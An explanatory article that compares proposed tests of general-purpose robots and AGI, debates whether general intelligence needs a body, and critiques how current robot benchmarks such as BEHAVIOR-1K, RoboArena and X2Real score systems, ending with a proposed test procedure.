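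| Test | One fixed system | Many tasks | Unrelated tasks | Human environment | Human standard | What could pass without being general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | Yes | No | No | Yes, a stranger's home | Partly: coffee to the householder's taste, but no time limit | A robot trained only to make coffee |
| Employment | Only if one system must learn the jobs | Yes | Yes | Not always, since employers can adapt workplaces | Yes, a paid worker | A separate machine for each job |
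| Flat-pack furniture | Yes | No | No | Not specified | Partly: correct assembly, but no time limit | A robot trained on one manufacturer's catalogue |
| Total Turing Test | Yes | Yes, if the test is long | Yes, if the test is long | Yes | Yes, but doing much better also fails | In a short test, a robot that pleads a bad back |
| Physical Turing Test | Not specified | Depends on the job | Depends on the job | Yes, in Fan's example | Yes, but doing much better may also fail | A team of single-purpose machines |

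The Total Turing Test comes closest to meeting all five conditions but is the hardest to run, because the judge would have to follow the robot through a large part of ordinary life. The coffee test is the easiest to run, and it is stricter about the human environment than the employment test.

### The suitcase packed too well

A robot could fail Harnad's and Fan's tests by being too good at a task, which could not happen in the other three. For example, a robot might pack suitcases better than any person, never forgetting anything or creasing a shirt, and always getting the case to within a few grams of the airline's limit. An owner who opened the case would soon suspect that a machine had packed it, and the robot would fail.

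The more suitcases the owner sees, the more likely they are to notice. Suppose people forget something on one trip in twenty. After 14 trips, about half of all human packers would still have a perfect record, so a perfect record would be weak evidence of a machine. After 100 trips, only about 0.6% of them would, and the owner could be almost certain that a machine had done the packing. A longer test therefore makes this robot more likely to fail. If the robot only had to do as well as a person, a longer test would strengthen the evidence that it did.

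To pass as human, the robot would sometimes have to leave out a phone charger on purpose. Turing expected his machine to need similar tricks, such as making deliberate mistakes in arithmetic. Such mistakes make sense in an imitation game, but buyers would not want them in a robot.

Harnad has a partial defence, because he was interested in whether a robot has a mind, and close resemblance to people may matter more for that than skill. The objection is stronger against Fan's test, which is about useful work, but Fan could easily answer it by letting a robot pass if its work is either indistinguishable from a person's or better.

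The one advantage of a human judge over a written success condition is that the judge can notice failures the testers did not foresee. For example, a robot that packs everything on the list but puts muddy boots on top of a white shirt may satisfy the condition, but any owner would object. To keep this advantage without penalising excellent work, testers could show owners two packed suitcases without revealing who packed which, and ask which one they would rather take. A robot whose suitcase they chose at least half the time would meet the human standard, and one whose suitcase they always chose would exceed it.

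### Does general intelligence need a body?

Most of these tests began as tests of intelligence, yet several prominent definitions of AGI leave out physical ability. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They give equal weight to ten abilities, including reasoning, memory and vision. They omit motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors and motors.

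One of their examples asks which path a zipper should follow to close a suitcase. A system that answers correctly gets credit for visual reasoning, even if it has no way to pull the zipper. The closest they come to testing a motor skill is moving a mouse pointer quickly and accurately, which is worth 1% of the total.

This separation is useful for measuring a robot's software alone, which requires a score that does not change when the robot's gripper breaks. A broken gripper may reduce the robot's coverage to zero, although its software is just as capable as before. Similarly, a person paralysed in an accident loses a great deal of physical ability without becoming less intelligent.

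Morris and colleagues, for different reasons, don't require physical ability for AGI, though they think it makes a system more general. They note that most definitions already concentrate on non-physical tasks, and that machines' physical abilities seem to lag behind their other abilities. They accept that a system might need a body to learn some cognitive tasks, so embodiment could be essential to some routes to AGI.

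The lag in machines' physical abilities is a weak reason for leaving physical tasks out, because it concerns what is hard for machines, not what intelligence is. But it may largely explain why definitions of AGI came to omit them. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that common definitions lost their connection with the physical world once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. If people narrowed the definition because the rest was too hard, a machine that meets it falls short of the original goal.

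Opinion is unsettled even among those who prefer the narrower definition. Marcus, who proposed the kitchen test, co-authored *A Definition of AGI*. Morris co-authored *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, whose list of cognitive abilities includes tool use and the control of "a body or robotic actuators". The paper says that touch, smell and a sense of temperature could be very useful to a system that helps with cooking, but does not cover them in detail because their importance for intelligent behaviour is unclear.

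Tan and Jaiswal (2023) argue in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment* that AGI needs a body. They anticipate the objection that navigation and motor control belong to robotics, not AGI, and reply that the same reasoning could be used to remove vision and language too, until only abstract planning was left. Early AI researchers worked with such abstractions and so left out many of the difficulties that a real system has to solve.

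Tan and Jaiswal add that even abstract planning depends on physical facts. A system can't plan a route for a robot without knowing whether the robot will fit under a beam or whether the floor will hold its weight. They also argue that language gives only a partial account of the world. Someone can explain in words why a banana is ripe enough to eat, but the explanation ultimately depends on people having eaten bananas of that colour without harm.

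These arguments show that a planner needs knowledge about bodies, but not that it needs a body of its own. An architect can design a ramp without ever having used a wheelchair. Recent robot experiments give some support to both sides. Pigey's general model supplied useful physical judgement in the tabletop tests, even though it was not built for any particular robot. But the Claude model that walked a robot into a bin made the sort of mistake Tan and Jaiswal would expect.

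Tan and Jaiswal also argue that, because no test of AGI is generally accepted, recognition will depend on a consensus among experts. They believe most discerning researchers will remain unconvinced until an AI system has controlled a robot successfully for a long time in uncontrolled, real situations. This is a prediction about what experts will accept, and it could be correct even if a system without a body were just as intelligent.

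*A call for embodied AI* (2024) also calls embodiment a necessary step towards AGI. Part of the disagreement is about how to define AGI. *Embodiment is indispensable for AGI*, a forum post, acknowledges that the answer depends on the definition and uses one that requires a machine to be at least as good as a person in every respect. Under that definition, AGI needs a body because people can do physical tasks such as making beds. Researchers can, however, investigate whether systems that learn by acting in the world understand it better than systems that learn only from text and pictures.

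### Good hands and poor conversation

A robot can be good at physical tasks but poor at conversation, so it helps to score the two abilities separately. A robot that can cook, clean, pack and play baseball as well as an ordinary adult could meet the functional definition even if it can only understand short requests and ask simple questions. Similarly, a human cleaner who shares only a few words with a household can do excellent work there, with some pointing. Poor conversation reduces the robot's coverage only where success depends on talking. If a tenth of the tasks needed a proper discussion, such as working out what to pack for a complicated trip, its coverage could not exceed 90%.

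The same robot would do badly under definitions of AGI. If it failed the tests of general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, it could score at most 70% on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale. Morris and colleagues reserve the label "general" for systems with a wide range of non-physical abilities, so a robot that could do every manual job might count as narrow in their table.

Conversely, software that reasons and converses as well as any educated adult could score 100% on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues and have a physical coverage of zero. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for AI that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. Neither the handy robot nor this software would qualify on its own.

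Combining the two might produce a machine that did, but adding up their scores could not establish this. Much would depend on the controls connecting them, as in Robocurve's bottle experiment. A company that connects excellent software to an excellent robot has built a new system, which would have to be tested from scratch.

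## How far current benchmarks measure the definition

A benchmark is a standard test that lets people compare systems. For robots, it has to fix the tasks, the robot, the scoring, and what practice entrants may have beforehand. Suppose two laboratories each announce that their robot successfully loads a dishwasher in 80% of attempts. The figures aren't comparable if one used plastic plates, counted a half-loaded rack as a success, or trained its robot in the same kitchen for a month.

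To measure the five-part definition, a benchmark would also need unrelated tasks, unaltered places and a record of how well people do the same tasks. No current benchmark has all three, partly because testing real robots is laborious.

### Why so few benchmarks use real robots

After a robot tidies a room, somebody has to make the same mess again before the next attempt, whereas a chatbot can go straight to the next question. Testing one robot on 100 tasks, ten times each, takes 250 hours if every attempt lasts 15 minutes including the reset. That is more than six working weeks, and the maker may well have a newer policy by then.

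*What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* describes a Meta competition in which home robots had to find an object and move it somewhere else. About 60 teams entered the simulated version, but the organisers tested only three entries on a real robot, in an apartment Meta had built for the purpose. The robot cost $25,000, probably too much for most teams to buy one to practise with.

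Real tests are also hard to repeat. Two laboratories could follow the same instructions with the same model of robot and get different results, because small differences between places or machines can change the outcome. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* gives several examples. A Fauna Robotics robot could walk on almost any surface, but failed on one particular rough, high-friction carpet. Some of Agility Robotics' older robots occasionally shut down while crouching because a chip had gradually bent out of position.

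Most benchmarks use simulation, in which a computer calculates how the robot and the objects would move. A simulation can run thousands of attempts at once and reset every room to exactly the same state. However, it contains only what its makers put in. Fetch Robotics tested a warehouse robot in a simulation where people always walked to the nearest robot. Real workers didn't, and this small difference greatly affected how well the company's software performed.

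### Where the 88% figure comes from

News reports in April 2026 said that robots fail at about 88% of household tasks, citing the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual review of AI by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Bug's *Humanoidni roboti ne uspijevaju dovršiti skoro 90 posto kućanskih zadataka*, a Croatian article, connects the figure to a benchmark called BEHAVIOR-1K. The best result on that benchmark was 12.4%, and the headlines reported the remaining 87.6% as the failure rate.

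BEHAVIOR-1K is a simulated benchmark of 1,000 everyday activities in settings such as houses, offices and restaurants. To choose the activities, researchers led by a Stanford group asked 1,461 people which jobs they would most like a robot to do for them. The simulator models cloth and liquids as well as solid objects. Each activity has a starting state and a list of conditions that a computer can check at the end. The robot must meet all of them to complete the activity. For putting away dishes, the conditions might be that every plate is in the cupboard and that the cupboard is shut.

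A 2025 competition used 50 of the 1,000 activities and supplied 200 demonstrations of each, recorded by people steering the simulated robot. The leading entry completed the whole activity in 12.4% of attempts. This score describes how one simulated robot performed on 50 activities for which it had plenty of training data.

ZDNet Korea's *똑똑한 휴머노이드 로봇, 가사노동은 초보…"집안 일 성공률 12%* (2026), which follows a Forbes article, reports that robots safely complete about 12% of tasks in real homes, but the tests did not take place in real homes. The word "safely" may have come from a different benchmark in the AI Index, in which the best model completed 64% of hazardous tasks safely.

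ZDNet Korea also contrasts the 12% with a success rate of 89.4% in "controlled" simulation, up from 48% in 2022. The 89.4% comes from RLBench, an older set of mostly short tasks for a robot arm. The gap between the two figures probably comes largely from differences in the length and difficulty of the tasks. It can't show how much worse robots do in reality, because RLBench and BEHAVIOR-1K are both simulations.

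The 12.4% is also an average over 50 activities, so it sets only an upper limit on coverage. It is equivalent to succeeding every time on 6.2 activities. If the human standard is a success rate of 0.9, the entry could have met it on at most six activities, or 12% coverage, and on none if its successes were spread evenly.

The number is also not an upper limit on what real robots can do. Figure's Helix 2.5 completed 56% of its attempts in 30 unfamiliar homes, according to Market Business News, although it had trained for all three of its tasks. BEHAVIOR-1K's activities were chosen using a survey of what people would like to hand over to a robot, which favours scrubbing floors over playing baseball.

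### Half marks for the wrong object

ZDNet Korea reports another BEHAVIOR-1K result, about 25% for the leading team, and adds that the full-completion rate was lower. The two figures are compatible because the higher one includes partial credit. A robot that meets three of an activity's four conditions gets three quarters of the credit.

Google DeepMind's scoring for its robot model Gemini Robotics 1.5 shows how partial credit can hide a failed task. On a packing task, a robot that packs the wrong object gets half the marks. If an owner asks a robot ten times to pack her glasses and it packs a mug each time, it scores 50 out of 100. A robot that packs the glasses five times and does nothing the other five times also scores 50. The score therefore doesn't distinguish a robot that does the task unreliably from one that can't do it at all.

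Partial credit is still useful to engineers. NVIDIA, which runs a simulated benchmark called RoboLab, argues that success rates alone show almost nothing about how a robot did a task. A robot that grasps the right object but drops it too early gets the same zero as one that never moves, while a robot that succeeds with slow, jerky movements gets full marks. When nearly every attempt fails, partial credit may be the only way to tell whether a software change has helped.

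It can also reverse a ranking. *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents* (Yuan, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports results on RoboDojo, a benchmark with 42 simulated tasks. On its long tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 8.25% of attempts and scored 21.45 out of 100. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model whose weights anyone can download, succeeded less often (6.25%) but scored higher (23.75). The two models used different control software. Coverage should count only completed tasks, so Astra did slightly better on this measure.

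### Ten tasks for a simulated humanoid

Partial credit accounts for ten of the 71 points that GPT-6.2 Astra scored on the humanoid benchmark Artificial Analysis (2026) released in November. If each of its 61 completed attempts earned full marks, its 39 failures averaged about 26 marks out of 100.

AA-Robotics-Sim v0.1 specifies the allowed preparation more carefully than most benchmarks. A model gets five practice runs at a task, after which it may keep only the notes and code it wrote. It is then tested on ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. The simulated robot is a Unitree G1 with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. A separate controller keeps the robot upright. Under the five-part definition, the system under test includes both this controller and the model's notes.

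Laurente-Ticong reports scores ranging from 29.1 for Claude Fable 5.1 to 71.0 for Astra, with Claude Fable 5.2 second at 57.5. All nine models got full marks for warehouse navigation. If the ten tasks have equal weight, this adds ten points to every total, and Claude Fable 5.1 averaged about 21 on the other nine tasks and Astra about 68.

Poor grasping was the common cause of the failures. Whenever a model put a box on a shelf, the robot had pressed the box between its palms without closing its fingers. That doesn't work for a sock, which helps explain why no laundry reached the washing machine. Astra's estimated coverage of 40% to 60% therefore depends heavily on how many of the ten tasks require a grip. It might have reached 100% on a list of only navigation tasks, and would probably have got zero on a list of laundry tasks.

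RoboDojo's ranking was just as sensitive to the choice of tasks. According to Understanding Robots, the earlier GPT-6 Astra briefly led the benchmark, ahead of models built for robots. It excelled at tasks that require some book learning, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, but struggled with precise ones, such as inserting tubes into a rack. The specialised models had the opposite strengths, so a couple more precision tasks could have put one of them first.

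Both benchmarks test tasks separately, whereas real jobs combine them. *Robots' Last Exam*, a benchmark released on 28 November 2026, includes 16 complete workflows, such as preparing a drink in a café, based on an American database of occupations. Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot làm trọn vẹn công việc* (2026) gives the first results for nine models. With free-floating grippers, Claude Fable 5.2 completed five workflows, Claude Opus 5.5 two and GPT-6.2 Astra one. None of the models completed any workflows when they controlled a simulated two-armed robot.

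The same models did much better on short tasks that began from a prepared state. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 46 of 80, or 57.5%. At that rate, it would complete five such tasks in a row only about 6% of the time, so a poor result on whole workflows is unsurprising. Sixteen failures also don't rule out some ability, since a model that succeeded 17% of the time would fail all 16 about one time in 20. But a home robot rarely starts from a prepared state. It has to continue from whatever state its previous step left, including any mistakes.

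### Blind comparisons on real arms

RoboArena is one of the few large benchmarks that use real robots. Volunteers run the tests, each with the same model of robot arm. In the first trial, people at seven universities made 612 comparisons between seven policies (*RoboArena*, 2025). A volunteer sets up any task on any table, runs two policies on it without knowing which is which, and records which did better. The policy runs on a server, so its maker doesn't have to send a robot anywhere.

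A rating system then combines the comparisons, much as in chess. On the usual chess scale, a player rated *R*ᴀ beats a player rated *R*ʙ with probability

*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ʙ − *R*ᴀ)/400))

Two players with equal ratings each win half the time, and a player rated 100 points higher than an opponent wins about 64% of the time. The system saves a lot of work because not every pair has to meet. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A is probably better than C. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* recommends tournaments for this reason, and adds that tasks from many different people make it harder to tune a policy to the test.

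In June 2026 a policy from the Chinese start-up Spirit led the RoboArena ratings with 1,924 points, ahead of an Nvidia model with 1,881, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese startup just dethroned Nvidia on the benchmark Nvidia helped build* (2026). The Star's *A Chinese robotics start-up beat Nvidia on a global AI ranking* (2026) puts another Nvidia model third with 1,763. If RoboArena uses the Elo scale, as chess does, Spirit's policy would beat the second-placed model about 56% of the time and the third about 72%. It would take roughly 250 direct comparisons to be reasonably sure that a policy winning 56% of them was the better one.

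Spirit's policy had few comparisons at that point, and the organisers now mark such entries as uncertain. They introduced the marks after some teams that had volunteered as evaluators often failed to finish their assigned evaluations. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* treats this as gaming the benchmark. Unfinished evaluations bias the ratings only if people stop for reasons related to the result. Suppose a team could identify its own policy and abandoned half of the comparisons it was losing. Against an equally good opponent, it would record two wins for every loss, and its rating would be 120 points too high.

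Even an accurate rating doesn't measure how often a policy succeeds. A policy that completes 4% of its tasks will beat one that completes 2%, and may get a high rating if all its rivals are poor. So ratings can't be converted into coverage. Testers could give them a fixed reference point by anonymously entering a skilled person who steers the same arm the policies use. A policy with the same rating as that person would be roughly as good as a human operator, though still worse than a human using their own hands.

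RoboArena is the closest of these benchmarks to a test with surprise tasks, because its volunteers are free to choose the tasks. But they don't choose at random, and the tasks have to suit a single arm on a table, so most involve picking things up and putting them down. The delay between the server and the arm also rules out fast tasks, such as catching a ball.

### What a simulated score predicts

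If simulated results reliably predicted real ones, testers could avoid most of this labour. The Chinese company X Square Robot built its X2Real benchmark for this purpose. It adjusted the simulated arms until their movements matched those of its real arms to within millimetres under the same commands, and it matched the cameras and lighting. *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) gives a correlation of 0.84 between simulated and real scores, where 1 would mean that the real scores rose exactly in line with the simulated ones.

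A correlation of 0.84 is high, and means the simulated scores account for about 71% of the variation in the real ones. But a correlation measures only whether the scores rise and fall together, not whether they match. If a robot's real success rate were always half its simulated rate, the correlation would still be a perfect 1. X Square Robot also measured the correlation with a model trained only on real data, so it may be lower for policies that trained in the simulator and learned its quirks.

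The 44 tasks include hammering, sweeping, handling moving objects and fetching things from another part of the room. Three are deliberately extreme. In one, the robot has to solve a five-disc Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes at least 31 moves. If each move succeeded 98% of the time and the robot couldn't recover from mistakes, it would finish 53% of the time.

Entrants can train on nearly 300 hours of simulated demonstrations, because current policies do poorly on such tasks without them. X Square Robot recorded the demonstrations in a plain virtual booth and runs the final test in varied rooms with different objects. The best of four policies succeeded 53.9% of the time in familiar conditions and 34.3% in unfamiliar ones. Reporting only the first figure would greatly overstate how well that policy would do in unfamiliar homes, even in simulation.

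### The condition nobody tests

| Benchmark | One fixed system | Many tasks | Unrelated tasks | Human environment | Human standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEHAVIOR-1K | One simulated body, but separate software for each task may pass | Yes: 50 of 1,000 in the 2025 competition | Partly: varied, but mostly chores | Simulated homes and workplaces | No |
| AA-Robotics-Sim | Yes, with notes and code from practice | Only ten | Partly: from a toy piano to a dishwasher | Simulated, with new rooms | No |
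| RoboArena | Yes: one policy on one type of arm | Yes | Mostly no: largely pick and place | Real tables, mostly in laboratories | No, policies compete with each other |
| X2Real | Depends on how each entrant trains | Yes: 44 | Partly: varied skills, mostly at a table | Simulated, with varied rooms | No |
| Robots' Last Exam | Yes, in the version with a robot body | 16 workflows | Partly: several kinds of workplace | Simulated cafés, shops and offices | No |

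The last column is the emptiest. None of these benchmarks scores people on the same tasks, so a result of 60% could be far below human level on an easy task or above it on a very hard one. They also do little to measure speed. PhAIL, a leaderboard for commercial robots, measures how many items a robot moves and how consistently it works over hundreds of runs, but it tests only one job, moving items from one bin to another.

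The first column has problems too. Yuan and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 22.5% of RoboDojo attempts with one set of control software and 46.7% with another, although they also clarified some of the instructions. A leaderboard that lists only "GPT-6 Astra" therefore doesn't identify the system tested. Anthropic combines results from several robot bodies into one score, on which Claude Mythos Preview got 0.389. This is a reasonable way to compare language models, but the score doesn't describe any single robot. Epoch AI's survey has the same limitation because it uses the best robot for each task.

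### A test of all five conditions

A test that covered the whole definition could use the following procedure.

1. The testers publish a range of tasks and places, from bedrooms to workshops and sports fields. They group related tasks into families and give each family equal weight.
2. The maker hands over one robot. The testers freeze its body, weights and control software, along with any remote model it uses.
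3. The testers draw 100 pairs of tasks and places at random. The maker doesn't learn what they are, and the robot hears each task only when it arrives.
4. In each place, the robot makes up to ten attempts. Ten adults from the general public make one attempt each, with the same instructions, tools, time limit and chance to look round.
5. Graders judge the finished work from photographs and measurements, without knowing who did it. A separate observer records damage, injuries and any help.
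6. The robot passes a pair if it succeeds at least as often as the adults did.

If most of the adults who set the standard fail a task, the instructions may be at fault. Yuan and colleagues found that RoboDojo's instructions for one task didn't make clear when to press a button, and that those for another didn't say how to arrange the blocks. Testers should look for such faults before they see the robot's results, or they may be tempted to drop the tasks it failed.

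Testing a hundred pairs would measure the robot's coverage fairly precisely. If it passed 60 of them, weighted equally, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 50% to 70%. If it passed all 100, the lower bound would be 97%, calculated the same way as the 95% bound for 59 surprise tasks.

On some days the robot should do several tasks in a row without a reset. It might play baseball and then pack a suitcase with its battery partly drained. The results of *Robots' Last Exam* suggest that this would be much harder than doing the tasks separately.

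The obvious objection is that the test would take too long. At 20 minutes per attempt, the robot's 1,000 attempts would take 333 hours, and the adults' attempts would take another 333. Weak robots would take less time to test. If nine of the ten adults succeed at a task, the robot can't match them after its second failure, so the testers can stop there. A robot that succeeds 20% of the time would average only 2.5 attempts per task and finish its part of the test in about 83 hours.

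Simulation could further reduce the amount of real testing needed without replacing it. Suppose a robot's simulated coverage of the whole range is 70%. Testers try a random sample of pairs both ways, and the robot passes 68% in simulation and 50% in reality. Because the simulation overestimated the sample's pass rate by 18 percentage points, the testers lower their estimate for the whole range to 52%. If real and simulated results had a correlation of 0.84 across pairs, testing about 30 pairs in reality would give as precise an estimate as testing 100 without the simulation. X Square Robot found that correlation on its own tasks, but pass-or-fail results across homes, workshops and baseball fields would probably agree less closely. The testers would have to measure the correlation for their own range before relying on the smaller sample.
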